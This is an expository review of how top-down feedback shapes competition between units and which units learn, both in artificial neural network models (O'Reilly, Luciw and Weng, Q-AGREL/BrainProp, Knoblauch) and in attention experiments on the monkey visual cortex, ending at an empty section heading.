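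| Layer | Handwriting only: B | 13 | With printed "13": B | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, shared by both inputs | 0.351 | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.376 |
| Lower, handwriting only | 0.612 | 0.613 | 0.427 | 0.402 |

Any network that combines the two inputs could have changed its answer in the upper layer. The lower layer received no printed text, so only feedback could have changed its code. However, that code only slightly favoured one answer to begin with, and this is a single example.

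In *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception*, Kim, Daniali and colleagues (2020) let every layer contribute directly to one reconstruction of the image. The part still missing from the reconstruction then drives all the units. A unit at the top can therefore suppress one at the bottom by reconstructing most of the feature that the lower unit responds to. Suppose an edge has a brightness of 1.0 and a face unit at the top already supplies 0.8 of it. The edge unit at the bottom receives only 0.2, so it stays inactive if its threshold is 0.3.

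Their model has one pathway trained on faces and another trained on general objects. When each pathway reconstructed images alone, its top layer responded about equally to faces and objects. When the two had to share the reconstruction, the face pathway's top layer responded roughly twice as strongly to faces as the object pathway's did. The two pathways had already learned different patterns, but their responses became selective only when they competed.

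Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of top-down connections in Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, isolated the effect of feedback by training the same two-layer network with and without it. As they varied how strongly the first layer penalised activity, feedback lowered the second layer's reconstruction error by an average of 42% to 73%, depending on which of four image collections they used. The first layer's error changed by between −5% and +7%. With feedback, the first layer settled on a slightly different code that was much easier for the second layer to reconstruct, and the network settled in fewer steps. The study measured reconstruction, so its results don't show whether the code is better for recognition.

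### Why two-way networks can generalise poorly

Feedback can also do harm. *Generalization in Interactive Networks* (O'Reilly, 2001) compared ordinary feedforward networks with two-way networks, in which the hidden and output units excite each other until their activity settles. Each input consisted of four small grids, each containing two of ten possible lines, and the network had to name the lines in every grid. O'Reilly used 100 of the about 4.1 million possible inputs for training and another 500 for testing.

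The two-way network settled twice on each training input, first without the correct output and then with it. Each weight changed in proportion to

x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where x and y are the activities at the two ends of the connection, plus marks the run with the correct output and minus the run without it. Feedback activity thus carried the error signal that backpropagation would otherwise supply. O'Reilly then added two things to this network. A k-winners rule kept about 25 of the 100 hidden units active, and a Hebbian rule moved the weights of active units towards their inputs, as in competitive learning.

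| Network | Test inputs with an error |
|---|---|
| Feedforward, backpropagation | 40% |
| Two-way, error-driven learning only | About 90% |
| Two-way, error-driven learning and competition | 99.2% |
| Two-way, error-driven learning, competition and Hebbian learning | 13.8% |
| Two-way, competition and Hebbian learning only | Failed to learn the training inputs |

O'Reilly explains the two-way network's failure with an example of coloured lights. Suppose a network learns to press buttons 1 and 2 for red and green, and buttons 1 and 3 for red and blue. If it has a separate hidden unit for each colour, it will press 2 and 3 for green and blue without further training. But in a two-way network, small differences can grow as the units excite one another, and the network may settle into a different pattern of activity for each pair of colours. Green and blue then produce a new pattern that training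 has not connected to any button.

The outputs fit this explanation. On test inputs, about 80% of the two-way network's outputs were not valid combinations of lines, compared with 40% for the feedforward network. In a second type of two-way network, O'Reilly varied the strength of the feedback. This network made about as many errors as the feedforward network when feedback was weak, and about as many as the first two-way network when feedback was strong.

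With both additions, many hidden units came to represent a single line in a single grid, so the network could combine them in new ways. The best of ten such networks made errors on 0.8% of the test inputs. All ten learned the training inputs within about ten passes through the data, but their results on new inputs didn't improve much until about 200 passes, which suggests that the slower Hebbian changes caused the improvement.

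Competition alone did not solve the problem. O'Reilly reports no network with error-driven and Hebbian learning but without competition, so the experiment shows that combining all three works, but not how much competition adds. The scores are also somewhat inflated because O'Reilly used each network's best test result during training.

On handwritten digits, networks with 64 hidden units misclassified 13.1% of test images with the full combination, 15.1% with feedforward backpropagation and 27.9% with the plain two-way method. A feedforward network with only 15 hidden units misclassified 12%. The additions made up for the accuracy lost to feedback, but gave the two-way network no clear advantage over a feedforward one.

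### Choosing the features of one object

When an image contains two objects, a network can combine features of both and identify an object that isn't there. Wyatte, Herd and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Competitive Inhibition and Top-Down Feedback in Binding*, studied these illusory conjunctions in a model of the visual cortex that learned by an extension of O'Reilly's method. Feedback supplied 10% to 20% of the input to each layer, and a k-winners rule kept roughly the same share of units active.

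When the model received an image of a gun and a bicycle, units for features the two objects share, such as horizontal edges, tended to respond first. Units for features of only one object responded next, and inhibition left one object's units active. Feedback could then strengthen the activity of units for the winning object's other features, including some that inhibition had suppressed.

With both feedback and inhibition, illusory conjunctions occurred on 4.7% of trials. Removing feedback after training left that rate virtually unchanged. The rate was 19.3% in a network with neither, but Wyatte and colleagues had to train that network separately by backpropagation, so inhibition may not account for the whole difference. They could not test feedback without inhibition, because activity would have risen until every unit was at its maximum.

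In this test, inhibition was mainly responsible for the model's correct choices. Feedback increased the activity of relevant units compared with irrelevant ones, but the model was already choosing correctly. Wyatte and colleagues expect feedback to matter more when part of an object is hidden. A partly visible fish can weakly activate "fish" units, which then increase the activity of units for features that are hard to see. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) starts from a similar hypothesis, that one feedforward pass is enough for familiar, clean images and that feedback is needed only for difficult ones.

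### Feedback without competition

Feedback can also select features when the units don't compete at all. Wybo, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways*, gave every hidden unit a separate gain for each task while keeping the same feedforward weights for all tasks. A unit's response is

y = max(0, g·(w·x − s) + b)

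where g is the gain for the current task, and the weights w, the shift s and the bias b are the same for every task. Changing g alters both how steeply the unit responds and how much input it needs to start responding. In this model the feedback carries information about the task, and does not depend on an earlier guess about the image.

Wybo and colleagues trained networks with one or four hidden layers of 50 units to divide points on a plane into two classes in 48 different ways, and the deeper network was more accurate. They then made 47 tasks from a collection of handwritten letters and digits, where each task was to tell one character from all the others. Networks whose units had separate gains and biases for each task did as well as networks with a separate output layer for each task. Networks in which only the gain changed between tasks, as in the formula, did slightly worse.

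The gains were more useful for learning new tasks. Wybo and colleagues trained networks on some of the tasks, froze the shared weights, and then trained only the task-specific parts on the rest. In networks with more than one hidden layer, changing the gains worked much better than adding new output layers. The researchers suggest that the later layers had discarded information that the first tasks didn't need, and that changing the gains in early layers could recover it.

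In a more realistic version with spiking neurons, the feedforward weights were fixed in advance and only the connections that carried the task signal were trained. The same neuron, given the same image, fired between zero and three times depending on the task. The network learned all 47 tasks when its fixed weights suited the images. With random weights it did barely better than chance, because feedback could only select from features that the feedforward weights already provided.

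Feedback can therefore change what a network does without competition between units. In Wybo and colleagues' networks, however, training had to find a suitable gain for every unit in every task. When units compete, strengthening one also weakens its rivals, so feedback does not need to adjust most units directly.

### When the first guess is wrong

If a provisional winner sends feedback to the units that support it, a wrong guess might reinforce itself. *More why, less how* (2021) objects that feedback in TRACE, a model of speech recognition, produces "reinforcement of the status quo", because the best-matching word sends activity back to its own speech sounds, which then strengthen the same word.

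The objection is strongest when the later layer has only the evidence the earlier units already reflect. But a word unit combines evidence from several sounds, so it can help identify an unclear one. *Lexical Feedback in the Time-Invariant String Kernel (TISK) Model* describes a well-known case in which people hear a sound between "s" and "sh" as "s" when it follows "ki", because "kiss" is a word and "kish" isn't.

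*Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models* defends feedback as an efficient way to deal with noisy or ambiguous speech. In *Commentary on “Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models”*, Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2018) accept that feedback helped TRACE recognise most, though not all, words in noise, but they deny that this settles the theoretical question. They have long argued that a feedforward system can combine the same evidence at a later stage. Such a system might well reach the same final answer, but the later stage would not change which earlier units win.

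Some networks correct their first guesses. In *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (2019), a network first classified a partly hidden digit as an 8 and then, correctly, as a 9. That network also had connections within each layer, so the correction may not have come from feedback alone.

Adaptive resonance theory protects most directly against a wrong guess, by silencing any category that fits badly. Sparse coding models rely on the original image, which keeps driving the lower layers but gives only partial protection. In *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021), feedback led a network to represent squares that were only suggested by the shapes around them, while the error signal from the image pulled it back towards the actual image. When Kim and colleagues showed their 2020 model ordinary objects while stimulating a face unit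 at 2,000 times the normal strength, parts of faces appeared in the reconstruction. The other units removed only some of the error.

Keeping feedback weak is another precaution, but it doesn't always work. In Wyatte and colleagues' model, if inhibition fails to silence the features of the wrong object, feedback strengthens the false combination of features. Selective tuning also strengthens the winning top unit, whether or not it is correct, although the losing top units stay active.

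Feedback that arrives late may also be too weak to replace a winner. When mutual inhibition is strong, as in Zhao and colleagues' example with k = 1.5, a unit that becomes active first can suppress a rival with a stronger input. If a unit with an input of 1.0 has already won, feedback has to multiply its rival's input of 0.9 by more than 1.67 to replace it, even though a factor of about 1.11 would make the two inputs equal. A reset avoids this problem by silencing the old winner first.

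## How does feedback change what the winning units learn?

Feedback activity stops when the network finishes processing an input, but it can leave lasting changes in the weights. If only the winners learn, feedback that changes which units win also changes which units learn. Feedback can also act as a plasticity gate, directly controlling which units learn.

### Adding the class to the competition

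In the earlier example, competitive learning split the inputs by brightness (3 or −3) rather than by the small mark that determined the label (0.5 or −0.5), because brightness varied much more. Suppose each unit also receives a class signal from above during training, s for one label and −s for the other. If two units split the inputs by brightness, the squared distance from each input to its unit is now 0.25 + s². If they split the inputs by the mark, it is still 9. Splitting by the mark is therefore better once s exceeds about 3, so the class signal has to vary about as much as the brightness to change what the units learn.

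Luciw and Weng (2010), in *Top–Down Connections in Self-Organizing Hebbian Networks*, built an image classifier on this principle. It has a layer of pixels, a layer of feature units that compete, and an output layer with one unit for each class. An image has thousands of pixels and the class signal only a few numbers, so they scale both to the same length before combining them. Each feature unit's score in the competition is

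score = (1 − α) × match to the image + α × match to the class signal

A match is 1 when the unit's weights point in the same direction as the signal and 0 when they are at right angles to it. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary competitive learning, while at 0.5 the image and the class contribute equally.

During training, the output unit for the correct class has an activity of 1 and the others have 0. This activity travels down through the same weights that carry activity up. A feature unit therefore matches the class signal well if its connection to that output unit is strong and its connections to the other output units are weak.

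Suppose a network is learning to tell handwritten fours from nines, which look alike, and it receives a four. For simplicity, the image has only two pixels, with values (0.8, 0.6). Unit M has learned from both digits, F only from fours and N only from nines.

| Unit | Image weights | Match to image | Match to class signal | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
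| F | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| N | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Without the class signal, M wins and F comes last. F wins at α = 0.3, as it would at any α above about 0.16.

The winner then moves towards the image:

w ← (1 − η)w + η·y·x

where y is the winner's response, which is 1 when there is a single winner. Each unit has its own learning rate η, which falls as the unit gains experience but never reaches zero. With η = 0.1, F's weights become (0.94, 0.31) and its match to the image rises from 0.94 to 0.95. If M had won, it would have moved towards this four, then towards the next nine, and stayed mixed.

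The class signal is absent once training ends. If the network received the same image without it right after this update, M would still win. But after nine such updates, with the learning rate held at 0.1, F matches the image better than M does and wins without the class signal.

Luciw and Weng arranged the feature units in a square grid and let a winner's immediate neighbours learn as well. Units for the same class ended up next to one another. Where two classes meet, a unit that learns from both may come to represent an image that belongs to neither. The class signal limits this problem because mixed units rarely win.

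They tested the method on photographs of 25 toys, with 200 views of each as it rotated, and kept every fifth view for testing. They trained five networks with the class signal and five without it at each of three sizes (400, 900 and 1,600 feature units). They switched off the top-down connections in every network during the test, so any advantage had to come from what the units had learned.

The networks trained with the class signal made fewer errors. Their units had also learned from a narrower mix of classes, as measured by entropy, and responses to each toy were more tightly grouped on the grid. The difference in errors was largest when units were scarce. With the class signal, a network of 400 units reached 99.6% of the performance of a 900-unit network without it. A larger layer has room to represent irrelevant features as well as useful ones, so it gains less from the class signal.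 Luciw and Weng tried between one and ten winners at test time and reported the best result for each kind of network, which slightly inflates all the scores.

The results were more modest on NORB, a collection of toy photographs in which the test toys differ from the training toys. A network with 1,600 feature units and the class signal misclassified 17.9% of test images. Giving each test image the label of the closest of the 24,300 training images gave an error rate of 18.4%. The best network, with 10,000 feature units, had an error rate of 12.6%, compared with 11.6% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time.

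### Learning a second task with the same units

If the class signal determines what units learn, changing the signal should reorganise them. Luciw and Weng tested this with a network of 400 feature units and ten toys, five of them vehicles and five animals. In the first stage, the class signal gave only the category, vehicle or animal. The units formed two large groups, with the individual toys mixed together within each.

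In the second stage, the network learned the names of the individual toys. When the signal gave both the category and the name, each group divided into subgroups for individual toys, and the network remained as good at categories as before. The units' average selectivity for a single toy rose by almost 20%, compared with about 5% in a network that kept learning only categories.

When the category was left out, by contrast, the network named every toy correctly but could no longer tell vehicles from animals. It got the category wrong for 48% of images, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The feature units had regrouped around individual toys, but their weights to the category outputs had not changed, so those outputs relied on units that now represented something else.

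Rehearsal largely fixed this. For each image, Luciw and Weng had the network choose a category, then fed that choice back down along with the toy's name. The network again named every toy correctly, and now miscategorised only 3.4% of images. Feedback can therefore protect old features as well as create new ones, even when the network generates the signal itself.

### One set of images, two ways to divide it

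When a network learns better features with a class signal, the extra input alone might explain the improvement. *A Feedback Model of Perceptual Learning and Categorisation* (Spratling and Johnson, 2006) describes a cleaner test, which kept the images the same and changed only the categories.

Their model has a lower layer of 29 units, each of which responds to one line segment or dot, and an upper layer of six units that learn. Each unit has two sets of inputs, modelled on the two main groups of dendrites in cortical pyramidal cells. Input from below drives the unit, and feedback modulates its response. Units in the same layer inhibit one another, so they compete to represent the image.

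The images were four patterns of lines on a three-by-three grid of dots. The patterns can be arranged in two rows and two columns so that the two in each row share some lines and the two in each column share others. Every time a pattern appeared, Spratling and Johnson added one extra line at random. They also sent the upper layer a signal giving the pattern's category. The categories were the rows in some runs and the columns in others.

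When rows were the categories, one upper unit learned the lines shared by the patterns in the top row and another learned those shared by the patterns in the bottom row in 17 of 20 runs. When columns were the categories, the units learned the lines shared by the patterns in each column in 19 of 20 runs. The category signal determined which two patterns each unit won for, and the unit kept the lines those patterns shared because they were present every time.

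The learned features then affected how the network processed new images. Spratling and Johnson presented an unfamiliar figure containing the three lines common to one row, without a category signal. In a network trained on rows, the upper unit for that row became strongly active, and its feedback increased the lower units' responses to those three lines. In a network trained on columns, neither part of the figure gained a consistent advantage. People behave similarly. In a 1994 experiment by Rachel Pevtzow and Robert Goldstone, participants found a part of a figure faster if it had helped them tell apart categories they had learned. However, the model is tiny and its lower-layer features were built in, so it shows only that feedback can determine how existing features are combined.

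Feedback can also reserve units for individual examples. In *Thalamo-cortical spiking model of incremental learning combining perception, context and NREM-sleep*, Golosio, De Luca and colleagues (2021) trained a network of spiking neurons on handwritten digits. During training, a context signal stimulated a different group of 20 neurons for each image. Neurons that received both the image and the context signal fired rapidly, which strengthened the connections carrying the image to them. At test, the context signal was absent and the groups competed through shared inhibition.

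With 20 training images for each digit, the most active group was correct for 88.6% of test images. An output layer that combined the groups for each digit raised this to 91.1%. Copying the label of the closest training image scored 90.4%. The network does something very similar, because each group stores a single example. The units are highly specialised, but most have not learned a feature that several images share.

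### Letting the chosen output decide what learns

The class signal in Luciw and Weng's network identifies the correct answer but not how much each unit contributes to reaching it. In deep networks, lacking this information can hurt performance. *Credit-based self organizing maps* attributes the poor performance of deep networks that contain self-organizing maps to a conflict between the map's updates, which move units towards their inputs, and training on the task, which moves them towards whatever improves the output. A plasticity gate can avoid this conflict by letting each unit learn according to its effect on the output.

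The model by Rombouts and colleagues, in which the chosen output tags connections for learning, belongs to a family that began with AGREL (attention-gated reinforcement learning). Pieter Roelfsema and Arjen van Ooyen published AGREL in 2005. Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema extended it from one hidden layer to several with Q-AGREL, described in *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain* (2018).

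Each output q in such a network is an estimate of the reward for choosing that option. The output units compete, and usually the largest wins. If the network chooses option s, it receives a reward r, which is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The reward prediction error is

δ = r − q_s

and training reduces half its square. With one hidden layer, q_s is the sum of each hidden unit's response times its output weight a to option s. If unit j is on, slightly increasing the weight on its connection from input i raises the unit's response in proportion to the input xᵢ, and this raises q_s in proportion to a. If the unit is off, nothing happens. The change that reduces the error fastest is therefore

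Δw = η · xᵢ · gⱼ · a · δ

where gⱼ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

Everything in this formula could be available at the connection. The input xᵢ arrives there, and gⱼ depends on the unit's own activity. The error δ is a single number, which a chemical such as dopamine could carry to the whole brain. The output weight a is harder to explain, because it belongs to a different connection. Q-AGREL supplies it through feedback. The winning output unit sends an activity of 1 back down, and if the feedback connection is as strong as the forward one, unit j receives exactly a. In deeper networks, only units that are on pass their feedback to the layer below.

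Feedback gates plasticity by determining which connections can change. Without it, every active connection would change after every reward or worse-than-expected outcome, including connections that had nothing to do with the choice. Networks trained that way learn poorly when they are deep or have many units.

We can compare this with backpropagation using the three hidden units from the first worked example. The input is (2, 1), so A, B and C respond with 2, 0 and 1. Suppose the second of three classes is correct, and the output weights to the three classes are (0.4, 0.1, 0) for A and (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for C. B is off, so its output weights don't matter. The signal to each hidden unit is the reward error times the feedback it receives.

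| Class chosen | Expected reward | Reward error | Signal to A | Signal to B | Signal to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Sum | | | −0.17 | 0 | 0.18 |

Backpropagation with a squared loss would send −0.17 to A and 0.18 to C in a single step, because it uses the errors of all three outputs. The attention-gated rule uses one row at a time, and each row is an exact gradient step for the chosen output, provided the feedback and forward weights are equal. If the network tried every class once before changing any weights, the total would match backpropagation.

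The network would choose class 1 here because it has the highest expected reward. With a learning rate of 0.05, one update to both sets of weights lowers that expectation from 0.6 to 0.42, while the expectation for class 2 stays at about 0.30. The network may make another mistake or two before it chooses the right answer.

Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema's *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (2020) describes a version called BrainProp and tests it in networks with up to eight hidden layers. Each network chose the class with the highest output 98% of the time and otherwise drew one at random, with higher-output classes more likely to be drawn. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 categories, and Tiny ImageNet has larger ones in 200. The table gives average test accuracies, with the number of passes through the training data in brackets.

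| Task | BrainProp | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.7% (51) | 98.5% (33) |
| CIFAR-10, deeper network | 88.9% (105) | 88.5% (97) |
| CIFAR-100, deeper network | 59.6% (218) | 63.4% (101) |
| Tiny ImageNet, deeper network | 47.5% (328) | 47.4% (101) |

These are strong results for a rule that never receives the correct answer after a mistake. Only CIFAR-100 shows a clear loss of accuracy, and Q-AGREL had a similar gap there in a smaller network (34.9% against 39.5% for backpropagation). The number of classes can't fully explain the gap, since Tiny ImageNet has twice as many. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the backpropagation networks used softmax outputs and a different loss.

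The NeurIPS meta-reviewer required *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (2020) to state clearly that it leaves the core AGREL rule unchanged, covers only tasks with a single choice at a time, and is not a complete solution. The method also requires equal forward and feedback weights, which is a strong assumption about the brain. Pozzi and colleagues argue that this could hold between small columns of cortex, though not between individual neurons, and that the learning rule itself can make the weights match.

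In all of these networks, the outputs compete, but the hidden units don't have to, and any number of them can be active. The feedback a hidden unit receives depends on its own connections to the chosen output, and a strong signal to one unit does not suppress another. Each update is a gradient step, so the rule adds no pressure to specialise beyond what gradient descent already provides. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the gate made the hidden units specialise. A designer can also gate learning by hand, by masking the gradients of particular units, but in these networks the gate depends on which output the network selects.

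### Feedback that can only be positive

When the network in the example chose class 1, unit C received feedback of −0.2. A computer can easily represent a negative value, but neurons can't fire at a negative rate. Most neurons also either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a regularity known as Dale's law.

Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, avoid negative signals by using pairs. They replace each hidden unit with an "on" unit and an "off" unit, which receive two inputs x₁ and x₂ and respond with

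on = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − θ), off = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − θ)

where the threshold θ is zero or more. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1, the on unit responds with 0.2 and the off unit is silent. At most one member of a pair can be active, so each pair is a small winner-take-all competition. The winner also determines where learning can happen, because feedback to the silent member's pathway is shut off.

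The feedback comes in two streams as well, one that strengthens connections and one that weakens them:

Δw = η · x · (strengthening feedback − weakening feedback)

If the input is 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the two streams carry 0.5 and 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06. Abel and Ullman prove that this rule gives the same updates as backpropagation in ReLU networks if the forward and feedback weights match. Corresponding forward and feedback connections also receive the same update, so weights that match at the start stay matched. On Tiny ImageNet, their networks were substantially more accurate than comparable ordinary networks.

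### Sending the correct answer backwards

In Knoblauch's *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (2026), the network only has to detect that its answer was wrong, and it uses no error signals for individual units. It then uses feedback to activate units associated with the right answer and links them to the image by Hebbian learning.

The main network has four hidden layers, divided into blocks of units. In each block, only the K units with the strongest input become active. Activity travels up from the image to the outputs. If the answer is correct, the connections between the active units become stronger. If it is wrong, the connections that led to it become weaker. Activity then travels up from the image again while a second wave of activity travels down from the correct output. The two waves meet in one of the hidden layers, and the connections between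 the patterns they have activated become stronger. A similar image is then more likely to activate units that lead to the correct output.

This combines both ways feedback affects learning. The backward wave determines which hidden units are active, and a signal shared by the whole network controls whether their connections strengthen or weaken.

Knoblauch tested the network on MNIST, reducing each pixel to black or white, and tuned the settings one after another.

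| Settings tuned so far | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with no weakening after errors | 84% |
| Strength of weakening after errors | 88.4% |
| Strengths of the corrective wave and of learning after correct answers | 89.5% |
| Share of possible connections present (20% was best) | 91.1% |
| Size of the region each unit receives input from | 92.3% |
| Number of blocks in each layer | 92.5% |
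| Units in each block and winners among them (2 of 80 was best) | 94.4% |

This network did best with strong competition. For every block size, accuracy was highest with one to three winners and fell steeply with more. Knoblauch chose each setting by its accuracy on the test images, so 94.4% overstates the network's accuracy on new ones. The 94.4% is also well below the 98.7% that BrainProp reached with a fully connected network.

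One reason may be that a label contains too little information to reconstruct an image. Thousands of different images of a four activate the same output unit, so a wave that starts there can't activate the hidden pattern for one particular image. Knoblauch partly compensates by attaching an output layer to every hidden layer, so that the correct answer enters at several levels. Another proposal is for the earlier upward activity to prepare the units that the backward wave should select. Knoblauch accepts that competing methods can be a few percentage points more accurate, but argues that they assume more about the brain's wiring.

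### Is a class signal just supervision?

A class signal gives the hidden layer the correct answer, so critics can reasonably call it supervised learning. The abstract of *learning regulated context relevant topographical map*, which describes a map organised partly by class labels, itself calls the top-down part supervised learning.

The objection matters most when comparing results. A network whose hidden units learn with labels should have to beat other networks that use labels, and Luciw and Weng's often doesn't. On MNIST, it misclassified 2.97% of test images with 10,000 feature units. Krotov and Hopfield's network made about half as many errors with 2,000 hidden units that learned without labels. This shows that a hidden layer can do well on this task without a class signal, but not that the signal was harmful, because the two networks also differ in how many hidden units contribute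 to each answer.

Luciw and Weng reply that their units use the label only indirectly, as activity arriving from the output layer. The class signal only makes some units more likely to win, and the winner then learns from the image, whereas backpropagation computes a separate change for every hidden unit. The network computes no output error and, unlike the older method learning vector quantization, never pushes a unit away from an image because it belongs to the wrong class. The designer also does not decide how many units each class gets, whereas Loverich's method assigns units to classes in advance.

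This reply describes a real difference in mechanism, but it doesn't make the learning unsupervised. A stronger reply is that the signal doesn't always have to come from a teacher. During rehearsal, Luciw and Weng's network supplied its own category signal, although it had first learned the categories from labels. In Golosio and colleagues' model, the context signal in the cortical layer identifies an individual image and carries no information about its class, so they call that part of the training unsupervised. The attention-gated networks depend on outside feedback, but they need less of it. After a wrong choice on CIFAR-100, the missing reward rules out only one of the 100 classes.

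## Does the brain select and train its neurons this way?

Feedback influences competition in the visual cortex of monkeys, but the outcome is usually a compromise between the competitors rather than a single winner. There is less evidence that feedback determines which neurons learn, and most of it comes from rodents.

### Two objects in one receptive field

A visual neuron responds only to objects in one part of the visual field, its receptive field. Near the centre of gaze, receptive fields are about 0.2 degrees across in the first visual area of the cortex (V1), 3 degrees in a later area, V4, and 25 degrees in the last part of the inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, argue that objects have to compete because a neuron with several objects in its receptive field can't give clear information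 about all of them at once.

In 1985, Moran and Desimone recorded from monkeys trained to attend to one location and ignore another. When both locations were inside the receptive field of a neuron in V4 or the inferior temporal cortex, the neuron's response to the ignored stimulus fell sharply. When one location was outside the receptive field, attention made no difference to V4 neurons. Attention also made no difference in V1, but receptive fields there were too small to hold both stimuli, so the experiment could not test competition within them.

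Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, measured this competition by showing monkeys two coloured bars, a "reference" and a "probe", separately and together. One V4 neuron fired 11.75 times a second for the reference alone and 4.51 times for a weak probe alone. It fired 5.31 times a second when both were present, so adding a bar that the neuron responded to made it fire less. With a stronger probe, which drew 17.80 spikes a second alone, the neuron fired 13.81 times a second for the pair.

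These responses are close to a weighted average:

response to pair = w × response to probe + (1 − w) × response to reference

Reynolds and colleagues then had the monkeys attend to one bar or the other. The table gives the average weight w on the probe, for 346 pairs of bars and 124 neurons.

| Area | Attending elsewhere | Attending to probe | Attending to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
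| V4 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Suppose a V4 neuron fires 20 times a second for the probe and 10 times for the reference. With these weights, it fires about 17 times a second when the monkey attends to the probe and 13 times when it attends to the reference, even though the image doesn't change. The ignored bar still gets a quarter to a third of the weight.

Attention appears to have a stronger effect if we count only the pairs for which its effect was statistically significant. In V4, the weight on the probe then shifts between 0.83 and 0.21. But for about a quarter of all pairs, adding the probe changed the response and attending to the reference did not detectably reduce that change.

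### Where the bias comes from

In Desimone and Duncan's account, known as biased competition, objects activate groups of neurons that compete automatically, and a top-down signal favours the neurons that match what the animal is looking for.

Some of their best evidence comes from an experiment by Leonardo Chelazzi and colleagues. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then saw two pictures and had to look at the one that matched. During the wait, neurons in the inferior temporal cortex that preferred the remembered picture fired more than those that preferred the other picture. When the two pictures appeared, both groups responded at first. Within 200 milliseconds, the neurons that preferred the wrong picture had become much less active, and stayed that way until after the eye movement. This is much closer to winner-take-all than the weighted averages in V2 and V4.

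The raised activity during the wait suggests that a bias arrives before the competition begins, but it doesn't show where the bias comes from. In 2003, Tirin Moore and Katherine Armstrong stimulated the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, with currents too weak to move the eyes. V4 neurons with receptive fields at the corresponding location responded more strongly to visual stimuli. The size of the increase depended partly on whether there were competing stimuli elsewhere. Stimulating sites that represented other locations could weaken the responses. This is direct evidence that activity in a frontal area can change the balance of responses in the visual cortex, although the stimulation may also spread through indirect pathways.

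What the bias acts on is less clear. Desimone and Duncan point out that a top-down signal could select either which neurons fire or which of a neuron's inputs drive it. Only the first resembles picking winners among hidden units. In the experiments by Reynolds and colleagues, the recorded neuron kept firing while control of its response shifted from one bar to the other. Any competition between neurons could have happened earlier in the pathway, and their model applies the attentional bias to the recorded neuron's inputs.

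### Sharing by division

Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, describe the competition as division. Each neuron has a stimulus drive E, which is how strongly the image would excite it without suppression or attention. Attention multiplies this drive by a factor A. The result is then divided by the pooled activity of many neurons:

R = A·E / (S + σ)

where S is the average of A·E over neurons with a wide range of preferred locations and features, and σ is a constant that keeps the response to faint stimuli small. A threshold then removes the weakest responses.

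Suppose one group of neurons prefers upward motion and another, equally large, prefers downward motion. Each stimulus gives the group that prefers it a drive of 10 and the other group none. Let σ be 1, let attention double the drive, and ignore the threshold for now.

| Stimuli | Attention | S | "Up" neurons | "Down" neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up only | None | 5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Both | None | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
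| Both | Up | 15 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Both | Down | 15 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

Attending to upward motion raises the drive of the "up" neurons, which raises the suppression they share with the "down" neurons. This lowers the response of the "down" neurons by about 31%, even though attention does not act on them directly.

The "down" neurons are still active. Both groups' drives are divided by the same number, so their responses keep the drives' 2:1 ratio. In the winner-take-all circuits described earlier, the weaker group could fall silent. Division behaves more like those circuits if each drive is squared first, which raises the ratio to 4:1, and a threshold of 0.7 would silence the "down" neurons in the second-to-last example. Softmax also divides by a shared total, but it can exaggerate differences much more because it takes exponentials first. Reynolds and Heeger used no exponent in their simulations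 but note that matching real recordings would require one.

The two accounts overlap. In 1999, Reynolds and colleagues illustrated biased competition with a circuit that already divided excitation by the sum of excitation, inhibition and a constant, so it also produced graded responses. Reynolds and Heeger present their model as a way to combine earlier theories, including biased competition.

What normalization adds is an explanation for cases with only one object. When the stimulus is small and attention is spread widely, the response to a stimulus of contrast c is proportional to

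c / (c + σ/γ)

where γ is the strength of attention. If σ is 20% contrast and γ is 2, attention raises the response to a stimulus at 10% contrast from 33% to 50% of the maximum. At full contrast, it only raises it from 83% to 91%. With a larger stimulus and a narrower focus of attention, the model predicts a substantial increase at high contrast too.

This could explain why two experiments on V4 disagreed. One from 2000 found only modest effects at high contrast, while one from 2006 found increases of about 80% at low contrast and 20% at high contrast. The later experiment used larger stimuli relative to the receptive fields. Reynolds and Heeger suggest that its monkeys also attended more narrowly, but neither experiment controlled this. The attention factor can in principle take any pattern across locations and features, so the model is hard to refute unless an experiment controls how the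 animal attends.

Normalization also predicts that attention matters when a competing object is just outside the receptive field, because such objects contribute to S. Moran and Desimone had found no such effect in V4. *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* (2016) tested this with recordings from 728 V4 neurons in two monkeys, and found that attention acts the same way on stimuli inside the receptive field and around it.

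### How feedback reaches the competing neurons

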